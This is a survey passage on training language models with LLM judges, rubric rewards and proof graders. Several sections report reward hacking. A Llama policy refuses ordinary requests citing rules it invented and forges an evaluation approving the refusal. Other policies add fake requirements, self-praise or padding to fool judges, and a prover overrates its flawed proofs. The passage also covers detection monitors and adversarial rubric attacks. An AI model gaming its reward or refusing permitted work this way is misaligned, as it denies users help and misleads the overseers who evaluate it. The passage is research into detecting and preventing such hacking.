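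In the self-competitive version, win counts probably don't reflect how much better one response is than another, although Wang and colleagues say that win counts do. Whenever the judge ranks four rollouts consistently, they have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, and GRPO gives them advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the best is much better than the others or only slightly better. Anchors handle equally good rollouts better, because all four can beat the same anchors and get equal rewards. But once a policy beats every anchor, it has nothing more to learn from them.

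For the main experiments, the researchers trained both kinds of reward model on HelpSteer3, a set of 40,500 human preferences. The generative judge also learned from the graders' written explanations. The policy, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reasoned before answering, but the reward models saw only the final response. These are the results with 8-billion-parameter reward models:

| Reward during training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
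|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Judge, token probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Judge, wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Judge, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Judge, anchors, 8 votes per comparison | 41.3 | 11.2 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

The last two columns matter most for reasoning, because those benchmarks have known answers. On MATH-500, counting wins against anchors scored almost 6 points higher than the scalar model, although no one had labeled the training data for mathematical correctness. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, training with either the scalar model or the token probabilities made the policy worse. Ranking avoided that loss but added at most two points. The graders had presumably rewarded replies that looked helpful, and a policy can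 get better at writing those while getting more facts wrong.

Using anchors takes less computation than comparing all pairs of rollouts only when there are fewer than half as many anchors as rollouts. Wang and colleagues present anchors as the method that needs less computation, and describe the computation for comparing all pairs as growing with m log m for m rollouts. However, their own count of pairs is m(m − 1)/2, which grows with the square of m. With the paper's standard settings of eight rollouts and eight anchors, comparing all pairs takes 28 judgments per prompt, while using anchors takes 64, or 512 with eight votes each.

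### Training against judges until they fail

The RLLM and RRC experiments measured the policies' gains, but neither checked whether the policies had exploited their judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this exploitation on general requests such as essays and advice.

The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B as the "gold" judge and treated its scores as correct. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores. Some of these smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, output only a score. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, were first trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores. They were then trained with GRPO on a reward of 1 − (error)²/81, so a score off by 3 still earned 0.89.

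Each small judge then supplied the reward for training three policies (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct) for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, which gave a finer signal than whole numbers. The gold judge periodically scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts as an oracle reward.

Policies trained with the score-only judges soon exploited them. Most eventually earned the full 9 points from the judge used in training, while their gold scores rose for a time and then collapsed, the same pattern as in the 2022 study of overoptimization. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. A KL penalty did not prevent it either, at any of four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric that the gold judge wrote for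 each prompt also made no lasting difference.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, slowly at first and then very fast from somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000. These judges had succeeded by the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, and the researchers then read the outputs.

The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge refused ordinary requests, citing rules it had invented, and added text designed to look like an independent evaluation approving the refusal. Liu and colleagues found this strategy in all 100 responses they inspected. The gold judge gave such responses high scores. Its instructions already included penalizing manipulative content, and it still failed to detect the trick after the researchers rewrote them to target it specifically.

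The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard v2, where GPT-4.1 compares responses with a baseline model's, this policy won 89.6% of the creative-writing comparisons, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. On the hard prompts, which include software and mathematics problems, it won 39.1%. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs, won 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. It had learned to add made-up requirements that its own response met, which GPT-4.1 tended to treat as the user's. The two Qwen policies trained with single-response judges did not reach comparable scores, and Liu and colleagues suppose that the base model explains the difference.

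An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore come close to o3 on a respected benchmark while failing to answer the question. This is a reason for caution about the other win rates in this section, including those for triplets and for removing GRPO's division. Nothing suggests that those policies cheated, but cheating would not show up in a win rate from a judge model. The results on mathematics competitions and MATH-500 are more trustworthy because they are scored against known answers.

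### Why the reasoning judges passed the audit

The judges' accuracy on ordinary responses did not predict what happened in training. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Qwen3 judge | Agreement | Gold scores of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
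| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed in a similar way |
| 4B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Very high |
| 4B, learned to reason through reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Collapsed in a similar way |
| 8B, learned to reason through reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Collapsed in a similar way |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than a point, but only the one that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning led to high gold scores, so written reasoning was evidently not enough by itself. When 8-billion-parameter judges imitated shorter reasoning, averaging 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982, the policies reached lower gold scores on average, and the judge with the shortest reasoning was exploited most severely.

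Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential for an effective judge. A less favorable explanation also fits their results. A small judge that learns to reason like the gold judge may also pick up its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool the small judge also fools the gold judge, and its gold score rises. If the small judge has different weaknesses, the policy learns tricks that the gold judge detects, and its gold score collapses. On this reading, both kinds of judge failed, and the gold scores differ only because the gold judge shares the weaknesses of one kind and not the other. The slow rise in the first several hundred steps may include real improvement, but the experiment had no independent measure of quality to confirm it.

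This also affects how the study compares with Huang and colleagues' verifier experiments, in which the discriminative xVerify resisted exploitation and a fine-tuned generative verifier did not. The studies differ in more than whether the judge writes out its reasoning, so their results need not contradict each other. xVerify had a short reference answer to compare with, and benchmark accuracy revealed which policy had exploited its verifier. Liu and colleagues' judges and auditor had no reference answer.

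## Rubrics scored by a language model

The judges in the last section had to determine what makes a response good. With a rubric, a developer defines part of this in advance, and the judge only has to check which criteria the response meets.

### From criteria to a reward

Suppose a user tells a medical assistant, "My chest has felt tight for an hour and my left arm aches." A rubric for this prompt might contain four criteria:

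| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 5 |
| Explains that the symptoms could mean a heart attack | 3 |
| Mentions other possible causes | 2 |
| Gives advice on long-term heart health | 2 |

The judge model reads the prompt, the response and the criteria, and gives each criterion a verdict c_j of 1 (met) or 0 (unmet). With weights w_j, the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

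r = Σ w_j · c_j / Σ w_j

A response that meets every criterion except the first earns (3 + 2 + 2)/12 = 7/12, or about 0.58. A response that only tells the user to call an ambulance earns 5/12, or about 0.42. If GRPO sampled only these two, their advantages would be +1 and −1, and the update would favor the response that omits the most important advice. The error comes from adding up the criteria as if one could make up for another, not from any mistake by the judge.

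RLVR is a special case of rubric scoring in which the only criterion is that the final answer matches the reference. Rubrics can also supplement this check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work on mathematics in which rubrics penalize spurious reasoning steps that a final-answer check would miss.

### Rubrics written with and without a reference answer

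Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained policies this way in medicine and science, using about 20,000 prompts for each. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics, GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science. For each prompt, the model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria, labeling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. A pitfall is a likely mistake, and a response earns the pitfall's weight by avoiding it.

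The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, produced 16 rollouts per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them in one of two ways. In explicit aggregation, it scored the response on each criterion separately, and a program computed the weighted sum. In implicit aggregation, it read the whole rubric and gave the response one rating from 1 to 10, which left the weighting of the criteria to the judge.

Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Rubrics produced relative gains over a policy trained on the same judge's ratings without a rubric. The gains were up to 31% on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as conciseness, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

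To find out what a reference answer adds, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
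| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric or a reference answer alone adds about 8 points to the bare rating, and a rubric written from a reference answer adds 12. The weakest rubric method beats showing the judge a reference answer by only 0.3 points, though the paper calls the difference significant. For a task with no reference answers, the relevant result is 32.0%.

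In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini also graded the policies' HealthBench answers, which is a weakness that Su and colleagues' tests share. The GPQA-Diamond result doesn't have this problem, but the gain there is much smaller.

### Checklists compared with reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tested a similar idea on ordinary user requests. Four small Qwen models answered each of 130,000 requests, with varying success. Given these responses, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct listed the ways a response could fail, turned them into yes-or-no requirements and gave each a weight from 0 to 100. Checklists that it generated from the request alone tended to repeat the request.

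The same 72-billion-parameter model scored responses from 0 to 100 on each requirement, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. Language models are poor at checking things like how often a letter occurs, so when a program could test a requirement exactly, the researchers gave its result the same weight as the model's score.

The researchers used the scores to label preference pairs and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of pairs instead of sampling new rollouts. For comparison, they also labeled pairs with two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, which ranked 4th and 24th on the first version of RewardBench. The table shows results on two benchmarks that test how well a model follows detailed instructions.

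| Source of the preference labels | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| 72B judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| 72B judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

Checklists were the only source of labels that improved the policy on all five benchmarks in the paper. The most informative comparison is with the same judge used without a checklist, because its labels made the policy worse on both benchmarks in the table. A high rank on RewardBench did not predict how useful a reward model would be in training, and Aggarwal and colleagues found the same for mathematics.

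These two benchmarks favor checklists somewhat because they measure how many stated requirements a response meets, which is nearly what the checklists measured. On AlpacaEval, which tests general helpfulness, the policy trained with Skywork did much better. DPO also gives a policy less opportunity than online reinforcement learning to exploit a scorer. Even so, in early experiments some policies wrote an overview of the response instead of the response. The researchers then added to every checklist a requirement that the response address the request directly.

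### Criteria that the judge wrongly credits

A rubric reward can be wrong because the judge marks an unmet criterion as met, or because the rubric omits something important, even if the judge applies it correctly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed the experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* to separate these two problems.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge in others. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but its scores did not affect training. Any gap between the judge's scores and the panel's therefore came from the judging, not the rubrics.

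Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria the judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, by weight, were rejected by all three panel members. They call this share the exploitation rate.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training (medicine, science) | 82.9%, 75.8% | 92.1%, 92.1% |
| Verdicts that wrongly accept (medicine, science) | 10.3%, 19.8% | 4.8%, 5.5% |
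| Wrongly credited new criteria, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Wrongly credited new criteria, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score of the medical policy: start, peak, end | 21.4, 29.3, 27.7 | 21.4, 31.9, 31.6 |

Under the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score leveled off. By the end of the medical run, almost two thirds of the credit the policy was newly learning to get was undeserved. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine, so a more capable policy did not avoid the problem.

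The exploitation rate can rise without the policy getting better at fooling the judge. The judge's verdicts are noisy, so some criteria will move from unmet to met by chance, and these make up a larger share of the new credits when real improvement slows. The decline on HealthBench is better evidence of harm, though the policy lost only about a fifth of its gain.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, then sorted the explanations into three types of failure:

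- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion requires several things, and the judge accepts some of them. A response might recommend a drug without the warning that the criterion also requires.
- **Treating something implied as stated (34.6%).** The judge infers a claim that the response never makes, or accepts a recommendation without the reason that should accompany it.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related concept in place of the required one, or credits a response for being on the right topic.

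The grading instructions already told the judge to reject a criterion if any part was missing. The strong judge made about one seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training. A developer can reduce the first type of error by splitting compound criteria into single requirements, so that the judge cannot give credit for meeting only part of one.

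### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

The panel requires three calls to expensive models per response. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. They give the policy the rubric as part of its instructions and sample ten responses to each test prompt. They then compute how probable the same policy finds those responses with and without the rubric:

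Δ = average of [log π(y | prompt) − log π(y | prompt, rubric)], per token

Δ is normally negative because the policy could see the rubric when it wrote the responses. For example, if the average log-probability per token is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, Δ is −0.3. As Δ approaches zero, the policy's writing without the rubric becomes more like its writing with it.

Across the four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving midway through training, while the training reward kept rising. The signal works because the policy can already follow a rubric it is shown. In medicine, the untrained model received 75% of the panel's reward when shown the rubric, while the policy trained with the weak judge never received more than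 about 38% without seeing it.

But the gap measures only how closely the policy follows its rubric, so it cannot detect a bad rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end of training, even though the panel's other judgments showed that the medical responses had become worse overall.

### How long policies take to find a judge's bias

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to see when a policy learns to exploit any one of them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, an environment that adds one known bias to the reward, much as Egashira and colleagues deliberately introduced a fault into a rule-based checker. One judge scores the response against its rubric. A second judge checks the response for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and adds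 0.5 if it finds one. The researchers train the policy on the sum and track the rubric score separately.

They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and medical prompts. They defined exploitation as beginning once the total reward had clearly diverged from the rubric score and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. The odds ratio in the table compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in successful ones.

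| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instruction following | A particular format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instruction following | Phrases of blessing | Not during the run | – |
| Medical | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
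| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Medical | A particular format | Not during the run | – |

Policies found a bias sooner when the feature it rewarded already tended to occur in good responses, because ordinary training then made that feature more common. Self-praise at first occurred mostly in poor responses, and policies took more than 450 steps to exploit the bias toward it. There were only six runs, but policies found the biases in the same order within each set of prompts and when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. A developer who finds nothing wrong with a run after 300 steps therefore can't conclude that the judge is safe.

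Once the policy discovered them, most features spread quickly, rising by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The format spread more slowly. Qwen3-4B could produce it only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features, so the policy had to learn to produce the format before it could use it often.

The bonus for self-praise did the most damage. Training without any added bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. General benchmarks did not always show such losses. On Arena-Hard, several policies that exploited a bias scored about the same as the untrained model.

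Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that looks for the start of exploitation in training logs, without access to the separate rubric score. It compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and then searches for the step where the change began. Its best version found all six cases, with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three, because a blessing at the end of one response looks harmless until most responses end with one.

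### Dropping criteria at random

A rubric normally stays the same throughout training, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward every time the policy uses it. Many criteria also recur across prompts, so a policy that learns to open with a bulleted summary can earn credit for being "well-organized" on almost every prompt.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) makes the reward less predictable by ignoring a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step, while always keeping at least three. All rollouts for a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, because otherwise GRPO would compare scores that measure different things. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method adds almost no overhead.

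GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward for training Qwen3 models. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much, graded their responses to separate benchmarks. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter models.

| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard: peak | HealthBench-Hard: steps 400–600 | ResearchQA: peak | ResearchQA: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
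| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised scores late in training by up to 7 points on ResearchQA, a set of questions about research topics, and by up to 3 points on HealthBench-Hard, where a 4-billion-parameter policy gained the most. It slowed the decline but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping at the peak would have given a better policy than training longer with dropout, but finding the peak requires a trusted judge. The reward on the training prompts did not show the peak, because it stayed near 95% or higher in all these runs.

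Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the rest no longer covered everything that mattered. Giving more weight to the criteria on which rollouts differed most also did worse. The policy may be learning to exploit those criteria.

Random dropout works less well when a rubric contains near-duplicate criteria. If two such criteria each have a 50% chance of removal, both are absent in only a quarter of the steps. Removing similar criteria together raises this to half, and it improved scores further at every model size. Yang, Guo and colleagues ran each condition once, so the pattern across sizes and subjects is more convincing than any single difference.

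### When the rubric omits what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a problem that a perfect judge would not have solved. They compared responses from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to those of the base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubrics, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they judged without them.

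Without rubrics, the judges also rated the responses on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Base model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The policy had learned to include more content. Its responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, with more factual claims and more false ones. The rubrics encouraged this because 90.2% of their weight was on criteria that reward the presence of something, and only 8.6% was on criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content. During training, the policy's success rate on the presence criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success rate on the penalty criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

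This imbalance is hard to avoid because an expert can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but not every false or irrelevant statement that a policy might add. Using the strong judge instead of the weak one did roughly halve the loss of overall quality in medicine.

The size of the reversal depends partly on the wording of the judging instructions. The instructions for judging without rubrics stressed factual correctness and required a long list with several errors to score below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medicine, but it counts against what the rubrics rewarded. On HealthBench prompts, the preference for the base model was much weaker, at 407 of 718 decided comparisons (57%). This policy had improved by about 10 points on HealthBench's own physician-written rubrics.

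### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that the weighted sum itself causes much of the harm, even when the criteria are good. The paper scores medical policies on coverage, using HealthBench's detailed rubrics, and on appropriateness, using a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. Training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained policy answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

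The researchers showed that the incentive existed before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A developer can run this test on any rubric without training a policy.

The proposed remedy, protocol-level rubrics (ProRubric), combines the criteria into two to five groups. A response earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. In the chest-pain example, the advice to call an ambulance (5) could form a group with the explanation of the danger (3), and the other two criteria could form another. The response without the ambulance advice would then score 4/12 instead of 7/12, while one that meets only the ambulance and danger criteria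 would still score 8/12. A response that only says to call an ambulance would fall to zero, so grouping penalizes some short, correct answers.

Grouping also changes what the policy gains by improving. If p_i is the probability of meeting criterion i, and these probabilities are independent, then

∂E[r]/∂p_i = (weight of the group / total weight) × product of the other p_j in the group

Suppose the policy becomes 10 percentage points more likely to explain the danger. Under the weighted sum, this adds 0.025 to the expected reward, whatever else the response contains. With grouping, the same change adds about 0.007 if the policy recommends an ambulance 10% of the time, and 0.06 if it does so 90% of the time.

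Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels its credit, such as advice that delays urgent care. These are the medical results, averaged over three runs:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped but not rewritten | 34.9 | 33.8 |
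| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shorter responses recovered almost none. So how the criteria are combined matters, at least in medicine. ProRubric had no real advantage there over implicit aggregation, the single overall rating that also worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. It did better in science, where it recovered 7.5 points, compared with at most 3.2 for the methods that kept the original wording.

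No version of the reward restored appropriateness to its starting level. Credit still adds up across groups, so longer responses still get more reward. Supervised fine-tuning on example responses from the same rubric dataset reached 66.3 for appropriateness, with coverage about as high as ProRubric's. For this task, fine-tuning worked better than any of the rubric rewards, although it lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by 12 points.

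The paper also gives a reason for caution about judges without rubrics. In medicine, two such judges preferred the untrained model to the one trained on a weighted sum. In science they disagreed, with GPT-5.6-luna preferring the untrained model in about 90% of comparisons and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about 1%.

### Training a model to write rubrics

The remedies so far take the criteria as given. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to write better criteria. Their system, Rubric-ARM, consists of two copies of Qwen3-8B. One reads a prompt and writes a rubric, and the other uses that rubric to decide which of two responses is better.

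Preference pairs provide an indirect test of a rubric, which has no answer key. If the judge picks the preferred response using the rubric, the rubric writer and the judge each earn a reward of 1. The judge also earns a reward for addressing every criterion in the required format. GRPO trains the two models in turn, holding one fixed while the other learns. Training the judge first in each cycle worked better, since an unreliable judge gives the rubric writer a noisy signal.

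Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% on ten benchmark measures of judging, compared with 70.1% for Rubric-RM, a similar pair of models trained only by imitation. The researchers then used Rubric-ARM to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. Rubric-ARM compared each rollout with the policy's greedy-decoded response in both orders of presentation, and the rollout's reward was the average of the two results. Training raised the policy's average score from 46.8 to 55.4. When RM-R1, a reasoning judge without a separate rubric writer, supplied the reward, the score reached 52.3. These benchmarks cover chat and instruction following, so the result provides little evidence about scientific or mathematical reasoning.

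Preference data also limits what the rubric writer can learn, because the writer is rewarded for criteria that separate two existing responses. If neither response contains a certain mistake, the writer gets no reward for a criterion that penalizes it, even if a policy would later earn more reward by making that mistake.

### Attacking a rubric before training starts

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately look for such mistakes. Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model wrote from the prompt. An attacker model then writes a response that should earn full marks despite a serious defect. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer was Paris, and the attacker's response placed Paris in Asia.

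The attack succeeds if the judge gives the response full marks and another model confirms that the defect is serious. A repair model then revises the rubric. RubricArmor accepts the revision only if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer model finds that the valid criteria are still intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds but stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

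The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs, measuring how often the better response scored higher. RubricArmor averaged 77.1%, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so the gain did not come from longer lists. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing a bad response.

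Rubric-ARM's rubric writer scored 68.5% in this comparison, below the unrepaired rubrics. It did better than they did on difficult chat questions but much worse on one of the mathematics sets (67.8% against 77.6%), which suggests that its skill did not transfer from the chat data it was trained on. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Rubric-ARM because it paired the 8-billion-parameter writer with GPT-4.1-mini instead of the judge it had trained with. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also wrote the other rubrics, which put Rubric-ARM's small writer at a further disadvantage.

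Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained three policies with GRPO on rubrics for 2,000 user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure, often by a point or two. The researchers did not track whether the policies found new ways to exploit the repaired rubrics. GPT-4.1, the same judge that Liu and colleagues' policy fooled with invented requirements, graded all the benchmarks, including Arena-Hard.

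## Grading proofs and reasoning steps

One false step in a proof can invalidate everything that depends on it, so a proof can't make up for the error by meeting other criteria, as a response can under most rubrics. The grader also can't rely on matching a final answer, because the problem already states the conclusion.

### Right answers from poor reasoning

Even a correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning, as when a student simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes.

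Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied what happens to a model's written reasoning when only its answer earns a reward. Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), tests whether the model uses what it writes. They cut the reasoning off after each of its T tokens and compute p_k, the probability that the model gives its original answer after only k tokens. They then compare p_k with p_T, the probability after the full reasoning:

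CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A CIR near zero means the model had in effect settled on its answer before it started to reason. The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. GPT-4o-mini reads the reasoning with the answer deleted, once with the question and once without, and SR is how often it reaches the same answer both times.

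The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell on 19 and SR on 17, and 18 ended with a CIR below 0.1. On puzzles where both measures ended low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The results show that the reward left the reasoning unconstrained. They don't show that the reasoning was wrong, because neither measure tests whether the steps are valid. Yu and colleagues raised both measures by fine-tuning on a few good examples first, or by adding the measures to the reward, which did not reduce accuracy.

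Chess gives more direct evidence about validity, because a chess engine can check each claim. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, taught Qwen3-8B to list candidate moves with an estimated win rate for each, and then trained it with GRPO:

| Training | Best move found | Average error in win rates | Chose the move it rated highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 21.2% | 31 points | 96.1% |
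| GRPO, reward for the move | 53.4% | 45 points | 72.1% |
| GRPO, reward for the move and each claim | 53.6% | 22 points | 97.8% |

Rewarding the model only for its chess moves improved its play but made its explanations worse. Checking the claims in the explanations as well fixed them without reducing accuracy. But few subjects have a checker like a chess engine, so a model has to check proofs written in ordinary prose.

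### A trained proof grader

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) trained a model to grade proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems, most of which ask for proofs, and had another DeepSeek model write candidate solutions. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal error or gap.

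The grader reads a problem and a proof, with no reference solution, and writes a summary of any flaws followed by a score s′. If the mathematicians' score was s, its reward is

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where R_format is 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 otherwise.

This reward doesn't depend on which flaws the grader reports. If a proof fails because it divides by zero, a grader that scores it 0 but reports a nonexistent sign error still gets the full reward. To prevent this, the mathematicians also scored the grader's analyses, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. It judges whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the grade. Multiplying the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score, R_meta, raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, but did not make the grader's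 proof scores more accurate. The meta-verifier itself measured the quality of the analyses, so the gain is in the proxy reward, and some of it may not be real.

The grader then supplied the reward for a prover. When the researchers asked the prover to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the grader easily found errors. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward. If the grader gives the proof s and the prover gives itself s′, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

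R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

Here R_meta scores the prover's analysis of its own proof. If that analysis is flawless, the rewards are:

| Grader's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A prover whose proof fails gets a higher reward for rating the proof as wrong than for rating it as correct, and it gets the highest reward for finding and repairing the flaws before it answers. The formula also gives GRPO a training signal when every proof in a group fails. If the prover rates one of four failed proofs as wrong and the other three as correct, the rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0. The first attempt then gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone correct proof would get under a yes-or-no reward. However, the formula measures honesty by agreement with the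 grader, so if the grader misses an error, a prover that also rates the proof as correct gets the full reward.

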